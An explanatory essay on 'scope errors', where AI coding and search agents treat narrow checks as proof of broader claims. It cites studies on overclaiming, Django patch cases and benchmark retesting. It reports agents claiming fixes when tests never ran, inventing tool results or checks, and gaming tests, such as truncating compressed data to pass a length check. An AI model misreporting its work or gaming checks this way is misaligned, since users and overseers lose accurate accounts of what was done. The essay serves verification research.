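# How AI agents treat a narrow check as proof of a broader claim

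## What a check establishes and what is claimed from it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by editing files, running programs, searching the web or taking other actions, and then tells a person what it did. The agent bases much of that report on checks it made along the way, such as running tests, opening a document or looking up a figure. It can quote the result of a check correctly and still make the mistake of concluding something from it that the check did not cover.

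In *The model will tell you it worked when it didn't*, the software developer Roland Leth (2026) describes a case from work with Claude Code, an agent that writes software. A change to Leth's food journal project added a safeguard but made one operation 22 times slower. The test suite still passed because the tests checked whether results were correct, not how long they took. Leth learned of the slowdown only because one test happened to have a time limit.

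The tests showed that the operations still gave correct answers. Leth calls "The tests pass" "a true sentence about the tests", but a person who reads it at the end of a report will usually take it to mean that the change to the journal is fine and can go out to users. That broader claim has several requirements, including acceptable speed. Apart from the one lucky time limit, the tests did not check speed.

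### Agents, tools, transcripts and judges

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tool calls. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) breaks a tool call into steps. The model picks a tool and writes a call with the tool's name and arguments. The tool returns a payload, and the model writes its response from that payload. If a customer asks for an account balance, the agent calls the bank's lookup tool with the account number and reports the figure it returns. The agent has no other way to get the balance, so its answer is only as good as the payload and the agent's reading of it. Coding agents open files, edit them and run commands the same way, as do search agents when they send queries and read pages.

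A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs part of a larger program and compares the output with what the test's author expected. Benchmarks also use tests to grade coding agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that gives an agent a reported problem from a popular Python project and accepts its solution only if the failing tests now pass and no existing test breaks. The benchmark uses these tests in place of the judgment of the person who wanted the problem fixed.

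The transcript is the full record of a run, including every message, tool call and tool result. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Judging the agent's report requires both, because the outcome determines whether the claim is true and the transcript shows what evidence the agent had when it made the claim.

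Few people have time to read long transcripts, so developers often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES (2026)) calls this kind of automated grading increasingly central to how organisations measure AI. A judge receives instructions and some material and returns a label or a score, which depends heavily on the material. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave their judge the agent's final reply and saved report, along with a computed list of the files whose contents had actually reached the agent, so that the judge had something to compare the reply with.

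### Scope error

A check is any procedure that returns a result about something. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) uses a broad definition that includes running tests, compiling the finished program, querying a service, and deliberately printing a file to look at it. It excludes a remark that the work "looks correct". The paper adds, "A narrow check still counts as verification of the property it checks." Narrowness is not a defect in a check, because every check is narrow in some respect.

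The scope of a check is the object, version, property, conditions and time for which its result holds. A scope error is treating a genuine result as if it established a claim outside that scope. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) states that a coding agent's result is authoritative only at the scope the agent actually executed. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) applies the same idea by recording each claim with its evidence, a verdict and a boundary. One may rely on a supported claim only inside its boundary.

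An agent makes a scope error when it presents a broader claim as if the check had established it. Inferring more than a test shows is not an error in itself, and software development depends on it. An agent can offer a broader conclusion as a guess, or write "the tests pass; I did not measure speed", without making a scope error.

### Five forms

An agent can check part of a set and make a claim about the whole. For example, it opens some of the files in a folder and reports that it has reviewed all of them, which is the situation Smyth and colleagues built their benchmark around. Quantifiers such as "all", "every" and "none" are the usual sign of such a claim. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system for judging agents' behaviour that accepts a criterion containing one of these words only when the evidence covers the entire set. "None" is probably the easiest to miss.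 Most readers will take "I found no security problems" to cover the files the agent never opened, even though it sounds modest.

In Leth's food journal example, the claim moves from correctness to overall fitness. Leth's second example is a feature that notified search engines whenever a page changed. It reported how many pages it had submitted, but that number counted attempts, and the receiving service had rejected every one. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) calls the kind of check that invites this error a "proxy". A proxy is a weaker test that a wrong answer could also pass, such as confirming that a program ran at all or that its output has the right shape.

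A result can also expire, or hold for one version and not the next. The developer Dan Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, describes a test that passed on a machine with version 24 of Node, the software that runs the project's code, but failed on version 26, which the project specified. The newer version was fast enough to read a cookie in the same millisecond it expired, when the cookie was still there. In another of Holloran's cases, a security audit of unchanged code passed at 03:13 and failed at 03:20 because somebody had published a new warning in the database the audit uses.

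Search agents are prone to answering a similar question instead of the one they were asked. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions about the Academy Award for Best Picture that differ only by a qualifier: which film officially won, and which film the presenters first announced. The user wants the official winner, but the agent finds a true statement about the film first announced and gives that film as the answer.

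In the remaining form, an agent checks a narrow group of cases and makes a claim about a wider one. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an example from finite element analysis, a method that simulates a physical object by dividing it into a mesh of small pieces. An agent's solver passed the agent's own tests but failed when the evaluators ran it on a distorted mesh. This resembles the move from part to whole, except that an agent can open every file in a folder but can't test a solver on every possible mesh. Some generalising is therefore unavoidable, and one can fairly ask whether the agent tried the kinds of case on which solvers tend to break.

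Real cases often fit more than one form. Several of Holloran's agents ran a project's ordinary style check and reported clean code, but the server that re-examines every proposed change ran a stricter version, which also looks for duplicated and overly complex code. One can describe this as taking a part for the whole or as taking one property for another. The choice matters little as long as one can say what the stricter version covered that the ordinary one did not.

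### Failures that look similar

An invented check is one that an agent reports but that never took place. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) gives a workable rule for spotting one, which is that the agent obtained no tool output but its answer asserts an action or result that could only have come from a tool. An invented check and an overstated real one can appear in the same document. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examines a research agent's report on some historical texts. As a robustness check, the agent claimed to have catalogued 30 passages of one kind and 14 of another, but its code contained no such catalogue, so the check was invented. The agent also overstated the reading it had done. It wrote that it had coded two primary texts "in full", but the downloads had broken off partway with a notice of truncation.

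An agent can also make a real tool call, get nothing usable back, and report a result anyway, which is closer to inventing a check than to overstating what one showed. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a banking tool returns a garbled string instead of a balance, and the agent tells the customer that the account holds $4,182.30.

Sometimes the fault is in the tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gives the example of a cache, a store of saved answers, that returns an out-of-date value in the correct format with no error message. An agent that repeats the value has reasoned properly from a bad result. Such a case can differ only slightly from a scope error. If the tool had supplied the date with the value and the agent had left it out, the mistake would have been the agent's. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) describes a related problem with scientific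 databases, where a missing qualifier, such as the organism a finding applies to, can change how the agent interprets the finding. Intermediate software may drop that qualifier before the agent sees it. Assigning the error therefore requires checking the transcript to see what reached the agent.

A model can also make a false statement with no check behind it, such as giving a wrong date from memory. Most people call this hallucination. Smyth and colleagues distinguish hallucinations, which one tests against the input or knowledge of the world, from overclaims, which one tests against the agent's own tool records. Overclaims and scope errors overlap only partly. An overclaim contradicts the transcript, as when an agent says it read every file and the transcript shows that it did not. A scope error may not contradict the transcript. For example, if the agent's tests never timed an operation,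 nothing in the transcript would contradict a claim about its speed.

Deliberate gaming of a test happens while the agent is doing the work, before anyone makes a claim from the result. The agent might write the expected answers directly into its program or tamper with the code that grades it. Anyone who cites the resulting pass as proof that the software works is also making a scope error. In a milder version, the agent doesn't tamper with anything. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns that a coding agent free to run the grading tests while it works can pass them without having built what the user asked for.

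### Why the error needs no intent and is hard to notice

None of the five forms requires intent to mislead. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming, and it makes sense to do the same for scope errors, since one can compare a claim with a check without knowing why the agent made the claim. After running a group of coding agents for five months, Holloran attributed most of their false reports to "lossy summaries" rather than deception. When Holloran asked one of the agents how it had verified the tests, it answered that it had read only the end of the output.

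A claim that goes beyond its check may still be true. The files an agent skipped may contain no defects, and a program tested on one version of Node may well run on the next. The agent has still made a scope error, because the check gave no grounds for the part of the claim it did not cover. A good outcome therefore does not show that the agent's reasoning was sound. It would also be wrong to treat every unsupported claim as false. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traces the numbers in papers written by research agents, and it refers any number its method cannot trace to a human reviewer rather than counting it as evidence of misconduct.

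Their paper also shows why ordinary fact-checking misses the error. One agent reported that a model had scored 0.1000. The value appears 24 times in the agent's files, so anyone who searched for it would have found it and accepted the claim. But the best-matching entry was a configuration setting, and human annotators judged that the number did not belong to the result the sentence described. Zhang and colleagues see the same difficulty in web search. A filter for unreliable sources or false statements can remove misinformation, but it lets through a true page about a related but different question, because nothing is wrong with the page in isolation.

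A report's tone doesn't help readers spot a mistaken success report either. Leth observes that such a report contains no hedging or vagueness to put a reader on guard, and that success reports are often correct, which teaches people to skim them. An LLM judge can also miss the mistake, as in the historical-texts case, where the judge gave the report full marks on every dimension without comparing it with the code the agent ran.

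To catch a scope error, a reader has to compare the claim with what the check covered, and reports often leave that out. Holloran quotes the line a test program prints after a successful run, "Tests 3933 passed (3933)", which gives the number of tests but not the version of Node they ran on.

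## Stating the scope of a check precisely

A more useful record than Holloran's line of test output would state which version of the code ran, what ran on it and what happened. Gao describes one piece of evidence by five items, written (h, c, p, o, w):

- h is a digest of the source code, a short string computed from the files. Any edit changes the string, so it identifies the exact version.
- c is the selected check, such as one named test.
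- p is the phase the run reached, for example starting up, preparing the test or executing its body.
- o is the operation the check concerns, such as a particular function.
- w is the witness, meaning what the run recorded.

Gao calls this "an accounting convention", so one can apply it by hand to any log. Suppose the user of a budgeting program asks a coding agent for a button that exports all transactions to a spreadsheet. The agent writes the export function and tests it. The record might list version 7c1e; the row-count test; test body completed; the export function; and 250 transactions in and 250 rows out. This supports very little beyond the statement that version 7c1e kept every row of the test data.

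The last two items are useful even when the test is named, because something other than the operation it was meant to examine can make it pass, as happened in one of Gao's repair cases.

None of the five items is specifically for conditions or time. Holloran's test passed on one version of Node and failed on another, but h, c, p and o would be the same for both runs. Gao treats a changed test environment as a different experiment, but anyone who uses the notation has to remember to write the environment down, either in c or as a sixth item.

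### PASS, FAIL and UNKNOWN

A check has one of three results. If the run reached its target, the result is PASS when the target behaved as the test required and FAIL when it did not. If the run broke down before reaching the target, the result is UNKNOWN.

In the budgeting program, a misspelt name in another file might crash the test program at startup, before the export function runs. The agent sees an error message and no passing test, which looks much like a failure, but the crash is not evidence about whether the export works.

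Gao planted two faults in Django, a Python web framework, and showed that a test that returns UNKNOWN may either pass or fail once it can reach its target. One fault broke a function only while the test program was starting, and the other broke it on every call. Ordinary runs gave UNKNOWN for both. Gao then substituted a working copy of the function during startup only, so that the test could reach its target. With this change, the program with the startup fault passed and the other failed. The PASS applies only to runs with the substitution, because the unmodified program can't start.

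Treating UNKNOWN as either PASS or FAIL is a scope error. An agent that treats it as FAIL is claiming that the export is defective based on a check that never ran the export, and it may start rewriting correct code.

### Writing the claim as requirements

"The export works" is too vague to compare with any record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) argues that a claim about an agent can be checked only if somebody has fixed four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. In the paper's teaching example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The paper rewrites this as the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy.

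The rewritten claim is narrower. It no longer covers emails without attachments, and it allows one approval to cover a batch of documents. If the firm audited the narrow claim but kept advertising the original, it would be making a scope error, but a reader could find the error by comparing the two sentences.

In this example, the user needs the export to include every transaction, keep the decimals in amounts, preserve accented letters in names, and process 100,000 transactions within ten seconds. The agent has tested the first three requirements on version 7c1e.

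| Requirement | Evidence on version 7c1e | Result |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: every transaction appears | row-count test | PASS |
| r₂: amounts keep their decimals | amounts test | PASS |
| r₃: accented letters survive | names test | PASS |
| r₄: 100,000 transactions in ten seconds | none | no result |

Whether the agent may now say that the export works depends on how one treats the empty row. *When Verification Fails* (Liu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models check scientific claims, sets out two rules. In these rules, C is the claim, R(C) is its set of requirements, E is the available evidence, and ⊨ means "establishes".

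The closed-world rule accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every requirement:

Accept C if and only if, for every r ∈ R(C), there is some S ⊆ E such that S ⊨ r.

The open-world rule accepts a claim unless something in the evidence contradicts it:

Reject C if and only if there is some S ⊆ E such that S ⊨ not-C. Otherwise accept.

The open-world rule accepts the claim because nothing in the table contradicts it. The closed-world rule rejects it because r₄ has no support. The rejection means only that nobody has timed the export, which may still be fast.

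The rules also require different amounts of work. The closed-world rule requires checking the whole list, whereas under the open-world rule one looks for a contradiction and accepts the claim if none turns up, however short the search. "I found no problems" is an open-world report. Language models often do something in between, checking only the most prominent requirement. When Liu and colleagues instructed Gemini 3.0 Flash to follow the stricter closed-world rule, it accepted fewer false claims but also rejected more true ones.

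A plain "reject" also fails to distinguish a claim the evidence refutes from a claim nobody has finished checking. Zhao and colleagues therefore use three verdicts: SUPPORTED, CONTRADICTED and UNDECIDABLE. A single email shown to have broken the policy contradicts the whole March claim, even if other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email and that each one complied. If a server has lost an hour of its log, and a required approval may have been in that hour, the email that needed the approval is undecidable and the auditor has to name the missing record. Under this scheme, "the export works" is undecidable because the timing run is missing, which is more useful to the report's reader than "rejected".

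The record can also list what a check did not establish. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites earlier formats that do this, including one that lists the claims a piece of evidence supports next to those it does not. With an entry such as "not supported: speed", the reader would not have to work out what the three tests left uncovered.

### A test for whether the evidence is enough

The word "establishes" is carrying a lot in these rules. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, give it an exact meaning. Let τ stand for a complete run of a system, φ(τ) for the evidence kept from that run, and C(τ) for whether the claim is true of it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim exactly when

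for all τ₁ and τ₂, if φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂), then C(τ₁) = C(τ₂).

In words, if two possible runs leave the same evidence, the claim must be true of both or false of both. A practical way to expose a scope error is therefore to describe two runs that leave the same evidence when the claim is true of only one. For example, one export function might handle 100,000 transactions in six seconds, while another takes four minutes. Both could produce identical results on the three tests in the table, so those results can't show whether the export is fast enough.

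Zhu and Chang applied the definition to twelve claims about simulated trades between buyer and seller agents. Neither the final scores nor the transcripts combined with outcomes were sufficient for any of the claims. The transcripts and outcomes omitted information such as the buyer's private valuation and the rules for choosing between offers. Detailed records of individual transactions, with the private data opened, were sufficient for six claims. The complete format was sufficient for all twelve, which is unsurprising because Zhu and Chang designed it around those claims. The result for transcripts is more instructive, because people often assume that a full transcript will let them check anything later.

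The definition covers only admissible runs, so whoever applies it may rule some possibilities out. Without that restriction, no finite set of tests would be sufficient for "the export works on every input", because a program could pass them all and still fail on an untested input. A developer might assume, for instance, that a function that handles 250 ordinary rows correctly will also handle 251. The developer must then write down that assumption so that others can dispute it.

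### Results that go stale

Suppose the agent notices the empty row, rewrites the export function to make it faster, and times the new version, e90b, which exports 100,000 transactions in six seconds. Every requirement now has a PASS next to it, and the agent reports that the export works.

The three earlier results belong to version 7c1e, however, and the timing result belongs to e90b. No single version has passed all four checks. The faster code may have gained its speed by handling amounts differently, and nobody has tested the decimals since. To catch this, the closed-world rule needs the version in it. Writing h* for the digest of the delivered code:

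Accept C if and only if, for every r ∈ R(C), there is a PASS for r whose h equals h*.

Gao scored a coding agent's repair as complete only if, among other conditions, the latest result of each named check was a PASS tied to the digest of the final source.

Exact matching is wasteful when applied to a whole project, because correcting a spelling mistake on a help page would void every test result. Tying a result only to the code it tested can leave the result standing when it should be void, because that code usually relies on other code that may change. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, tie each result to the tested module and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. They compute each module's hash (or digest) from its own contents and the hashes of the modules it uses, so a change to one module alters the hash of every module that depends on it. They prove that under this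 scheme a result goes stale if and only if the tested module or one of its dependencies has changed.

In a simulation of random edits to five public software projects, hashing only the tested module missed between 23% and 68% of the results that needed re-checking when four modules were edited. Hashing the whole project missed none but invalidated every result. The proposed scheme called for re-checking 7.9% of results in FastAPI, where most modules have few dependents, and 81.9% in Gin, which has only seven modules. The amount of work the scheme saves depends mostly on how the project is structured.

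Gao's earlier *Executable Code Knowledge* (2026) tracks changes more finely, by hashing individual functions instead of whole files. In a trial, it flagged all 50 relevant changes and none of 17 unrelated ones, whereas a previous version that hashed whole files had wrongly flagged unrelated edits in the same file. The edits were made for the trial, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle developers' ordinary changes.

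A digest can only reveal changes in what went into it. Tiwari and colleagues find dependencies partly by searching the code for import statements, which they acknowledge misses modules loaded at runtime. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) adds that changes to the compiler, the runtime or background assumptions can invalidate evidence or make its relevance uncertain. Holloran's security audit expired in seven minutes without any edit to the code. Requirements can change too. If the user now needs 200,000 transactions in ten seconds, the test results no longer support the claim, even though neither they nor the code has changed.

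### Partial checking as sampling

Checking every requirement is the obvious remedy when there are four, but when there are a hundred, an agent or a person may check only some and hope the rest are similar. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculate how useful this partial checking is in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In their example, a language model draws up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organizer has a complete list of 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. For each check, the organizer picks one requirement at random from the full list, so the same one may come up again, and compares it with the original records.

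Take the hardest case, in which exactly one requirement is broken. The calculation goes as follows.

1. A random draw picks the broken requirement with probability 1/100.
2. The organizer carries out a check correctly with probability 0.9. One check therefore exposes the conflict with probability of at least 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.
3. The faulty schedule passes one check with probability of at most 1 − 0.009 = 0.991, and passes n checks in a row with probability of at most 0.991ⁿ.
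4. To keep the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5%, n must satisfy 0.991ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.991 ≈ 331.4, or 332 passed checks.

That is more than three times the number of requirements, mainly because a random draw so seldom lands on the one broken item. The organizer's mistakes add little, since even a perfect checker drawing at random would need 299 passes. A perfect checker who went through the list once would settle the question in 100 checks.

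By the same formula, a schedule with one conflict still has up to an 83% chance of passing 20 random checks. If ten requirements were broken instead of one, 32 passes would be enough. A random sample is therefore good at detecting widespread failure but provides poor support for a claim containing "all" or "none".

The 5% is an upper limit on how often the organizer would accept a schedule that has a conflict. The probability that an accepted schedule has a conflict is a different number, because it also depends on how often the model produces faulty schedules.

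Long reviews also make it hard for a correct schedule to pass. A person who is right nine times in ten will get about 33 of 332 checks wrong. If those mistakes look like conflicts, the reviewer will almost certainly reject a correct schedule. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc conclude that when a review needs more reliable work than the reviewer can supply, it is better to improve the checks or the tools.

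The result also depends on the draws being random. If the organizer draws at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows up whatever looks suspicious, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663. Following suspicions may well uncover a conflict sooner, but nobody can say beforehand how often it will, so the calculation leaves it out. A coding agent that decides for itself which files to open or which tests to write makes no random draws, so the formula gives no assurance however many of its checks pass.

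### Who writes the list

Everything so far assumes that the list of requirements is correct. In the conference example, the organizer writes the list before questioning the model, so the model's answers can't change what is checked. But if the organizer forgets about room sizes, a schedule can satisfy all 100 requirements and still send 300 people to a room that holds 50. If the list for Leth's food journal had covered only correct results, the slow version would have passed under the closed-world rule. Formal specifications of programs can be incomplete in the same way.

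Fixing the list early prevents people from dropping inconvenient items afterwards. Zhu and Chang require a signed list of all planned runs before the first one starts, so that a missing result leaves a visible gap. In a trial with 30 runs, withholding one final record changed the coverage verdict from Pass to Inconclusive. Their method can't detect a list that was biased from the start. They also tested whether an independent reader could understand their specification, and concluded that it was still ambiguous.

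A requirement can be too broad for its check. Requirement r₃, "Accented letters survive", covers all names, but the agent's test may have tried only three. The PASS for r₃ then supports a narrower claim than the one written beside it in the table. Splitting r₃ into smaller requirements, by alphabet or type of accent, can help, but at some point a person has to judge whether the cases tried are representative. For some requirements, even that doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues say their records can't settle whether an agent "discloses no identifying information", because applying that rule means interpreting what each message reveals.

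## Tests that pass without showing the requested behaviour

A complete list of requirements with a PASS beside every item can still mislead, because a test sometimes passes for a reason unrelated to the requirement. Gao, studying how coding agents repair Django, found a case where the agent put the right call in the wrong place and the test still passed.

### The Django flush repair

Programs often hold printed text in memory and send it in batches. Flushing sends the held text at once, so a user can see "Working..." while a long job is still running. Django's commands print through a wrapper object that passes text to the real output stream. Calling flush on the wrapper did not flush that stream, and the task was to make it do so.

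Gao gave the task to two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Devstral Small 2, under two conditions each. Devstral gave the wrapper a flush method that calls the stream's own flush if the stream has one. Qwen instead added a flush to the end of the wrapper's write method under both conditions. Every write then flushed the stream, but an explicit call to flush still did nothing.

Django's test for this repair uses a mock, a stand-in that records whether anything has called the stream's flush. The test runs in this order:

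1. Write "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. Call the wrapper's flush.
3. Write "OK" to the wrapper.
4. Check that something has called the stream's flush.

Qwen's patch passed at step 4 because the writes in steps 1 and 3 each flushed the stream. Step 2, the only step that used the requested feature, did not contribute to the pass. The patch also passed the other official tests Gao had selected, and both times the agent reported the issue as fixed.

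Gao wrote a follow-up test that clears the mock's record after a write and then calls flush, so any flush on the record must come from that explicit call. Devstral's patches and the project's own fix passed, and Qwen's patch failed.

Qwen's patch flushes after every write, which leaves nothing in memory for an explicit flush to send as long as all the text goes through the wrapper. When Gao wrote directly to the underlying stream and then called the wrapper's flush, the patch flushed nothing. The patch also raises an error when an output object can write but has no flush, because it tries to flush after every write. Django had always accepted such objects.

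| Version of the code | Official test | Flushes from the explicit call | Follow-up test with reset | Output without flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | FAIL | 0 | FAIL | PASS |
| Project's own fix | PASS | 1 | PASS | PASS |
| Qwen's patch | PASS | 0 | FAIL | FAIL |
| Devstral's patches | PASS | 1 | PASS | PASS |

The official test can pass for the wrong reason even when the code is correct. Gao expected the project's own fix to produce one flush during the test and recorded two. The second most likely came from Python, which flushes a stream when it discards the object. Gao then deleted step 2, so nothing in the test called flush, and the project's fix still passed. When Gao bypassed the wrapper's writes as well, the fix failed only once the test kept the wrapper alive. A flush at cleanup is useful, but it comes too late for a user who is waiting to see "Working...".

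The agent's claim was about `flush`, but the recorded event came from `write`. In Gao's five-part evidence record, this difference appears in two parts, the operation and the witness.

### Identical results, different behaviour

Gao uses the flush patches to show how little a common check of a test's relevance to a bug can establish. The check runs the test on three versions of the code: the faulty original, the candidate patch and the project's own fix. If the original fails and the other two pass, the test seems to have detected the bug and confirmed the repair.

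Let T(P) be the three results for a patch P. Let O(P) be 1 if an explicit flush reaches the stream in the follow-up test, and 0 if it does not. For the two models' patches,

T(Qwen) = T(Devstral) = (FAIL, PASS, PASS), but O(Qwen) = 0 and O(Devstral) = 1.

Any rule that uses only T must give both patches the same verdict. Accepting both lets through a patch that doesn't do what the user asked, while rejecting both discards a good repair. A more capable judge would do no better, because T doesn't contain the information that separates the patches. The pair is a real example of the case that Zhu and Chang's definition rules out, where two runs leave the same evidence but the claim is true of only one.

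A test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the fixed code can distinguish those two versions, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. But a new patch is a third version, and it may differ from the official fix in ways the test doesn't cover.

The argument applies only to the three results and does not show that tests are useless. A record of which line caused each flush would distinguish the two patches. Gao also says that the pair does not refute the richer method in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026). That method records each command an agent used to check its work, along with the exact state of the code at that moment, and replays the command on the original code, the candidate fix and the official fix. It then classifies each check as one that detects the bug, one that only confirms that older features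 still work, or one that is misleading.

Xu and Wu also tried telling agents how their checks had behaved on the original code. An agent that learns its test also passes on the broken code has reason to look for a better one. Compared with a reminder designed to draw the same amount of attention, this information reduced the share of runs that ended on inadequate evidence by 7.8 percentage points, with no detectable drop in repair success.

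### Failed starts, stand-ins and warm-up

In another of Gao's Django tasks, an agent running Devstral edited a function that Django's test program calls at startup, using a name that the file had never imported. The program crashed before it reached either of the two requested test suites. Both results were UNKNOWN, but the agent reported a fix. Three attempts by Qwen on the same issue also blocked startup, but those agents ended without claiming success.

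Gao then ran the four patches with the original function in place only during startup. Both target tests now ran, and all four patches failed both. The claimed fix was therefore both unsupported and wrong. The ordinary error message showed that the tests had not run, which would have been enough to prevent the claim.

Something similar happened in a repair of pytest, a Python testing tool. Qwen had accidentally deleted a return value from a neighbouring function that pytest uses at startup, which caused a crash. Restoring the return value let the tests run, and three passed, but the requested test failed. The crash had hidden an unrepaired bug with a separate cause.

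Developers often replace a slow or inconvenient part of a program with a stand-in during testing. Gao searched 2,283 submissions by coding agents for scripts that did this and found 35 possible cases, five of which qualified for study. In all five, the script passed on the agent's patch, but the real operation failed. The scripts also passed on the original code, so passing could not show that the agent had fixed the problem. Two of the five agents submitted their work after the script passed, and the other three ran out of budget.

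One of the five scripts looked especially convincing because it imported the real Django and ran some of its database code. The bug concerned the order of a database query's results, but the script used a mock that supplied ready-made results, so the code that builds the ordering never ran. A reviewer therefore has to check that the operation in question ran, not just that real Django code appears in the transcript. All five patches failed direct tests of the real operation.

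The remaining case comes from zstd, a compression library written in C, and involves no agent. The decoder was not supposed to request new memory during a call. On an empty piece of compressed data, the old code requested four bytes the first time and none after a warm-up call, while the repaired code requested none either time. Both versions would pass a test that warms up the decoder before measuring, but that result would hold only for later calls. This matters to a program with no memory to spare on the first call. When Gao refused memory requests during the measurement, the old version failed on first use and succeeded after warm-up.

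### Limits of the repair cases

Gao's main set of repairs contains 118 attempts on 31 tasks. Gao picked the tasks for their relevance to the mechanisms under study, so they are not a random sample. Both models are small by current standards. Gao designed many of the follow-up tests after reading the source code or seeing the patch. Gao says the cases don't show how common the problem is.

The identical-outcomes argument still holds despite these limits, because a single pair of patches is enough to show that the three results can't establish whether the requested behaviour is present. But the flush case doesn't show that current agents often make this error, or that most tests are this loose.

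A more serious limit is that existing tests already caught several of the faults. In one pytest task, a function returned any recorded warning in the requested category or its subcategories, and both models changed it to require an exact match. The agents ran two tests, both passed, and they reported a fix. The patch fails the project's wider test suite, with no changes to the tests. In a Django task, Qwen repaired one kind of sorting and broke another, which the project's own tests also catch.

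The practical advice for faults like these is to run the whole test suite before reporting success, and Gao concedes that the study shows no advantage over doing that. The agents still made a scope error by claiming a complete repair after running a few selected tests. The flush case is stronger evidence that better tests are needed, because Qwen's patch also passed the additional official tests.

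### Retesting patches that had already passed

To find out how often this happens, researchers have to take many patches that passed their official tests and check each one again more strictly. Researchers in automated repair call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" if it meets the requirement. The studies below try to measure how often plausible patches are incorrect.

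In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from the 30 agents ranked highest on the benchmark at the end of 2025. The researchers used GPT-5 to write more tests in two stages. They first wrote tests for code that the repair affected but the existing tests never ran. They then had the model write deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and added tests to reject them.

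The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. At least one accepted patch failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Test quality can therefore change agents' rankings as well as their scores.

One task was to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so the project's fix converts the password to text first. The official test used a password that was already text, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed once the test used a number as the password.

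Stronger tests can require behaviour that the issue didn't request. In this example, the issue asked for the new method, but the conversion comes from the project's fix. Most developers would probably agree that a working solution has to handle passwords the old code accepted, but in other tasks a new test might only enforce a choice the original developer happened to make. Yu and colleagues inspected the added tests for all 500 tasks and found that those for 53 tasks enforced such choices. They revised or removed those parts before reporting the 2,184 rejections.

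Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks with over-strict tests, not the share of good patches that those tests reject. Leaving out the 53 tasks is a more useful safeguard. The remaining tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrected tests.

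In a sample of 100 rejected patches, Yu and colleagues attributed 47 failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Both are failures of behaviour rather than style. The analysis classifies the patches by type of error and does not estimate how many were wrongly rejected.

The number of failures also depends on how thorough the tests are. An earlier method, UTBoost, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. Even the stronger tests can miss faults, so neither number is the true count of incorrect patches.

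*PatchDiff*, an earlier study that Wu and colleagues review, helps separate the effect of running more existing tests from that of writing new ones. It examined 877 accepted patches. Running all the project developers' tests exposed 68 faulty patches. Comparing each patch with the official fix on newly generated inputs flagged 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had missed. But a patch can differ from the official fix without being wrong. When people examined 77 of the flagged patches, they judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51. In most of those undecided cases, the task description probably did not say what the program should do with the input.

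### Newer agents and tests based on the request

In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write new tests from the task description and use the official solution only to check them. For each attempt that passed a benchmark, an AI agent lists the task's requirements, looks for ones the attempt may have broken, and writes a test. It keeps the test only if the official solution passes. A second agent then reads the task description and rejects any test of behaviour the description does not require. An attempt counts as faulty only if it fails a test that survived both steps.

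They examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and found that 1,545, or 34.4%, broke a requirement.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Attempts that broke a requirement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

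DeepSWE strongly affects the overall figure because it supplied nearly two-thirds of the attempts. It has only 113 tasks, so one weak test can let through many attempts with the same fault. SWE-Marathon has the highest rate, but only 28 passing attempts from two tasks. The spread across benchmarks is therefore more informative than the average. The tests for DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon were written from scratch, partly to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from software projects, yet these two benchmarks have the highest rates.

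In one DeepSWE task, the official test checked that one compressed snapshot was shorter than another. The agent's program cut bytes off the end of the data until the comparison passed. The resulting snapshot met the length requirement, but it was no longer valid compressed data and would have been useless to a user who tried to open it.

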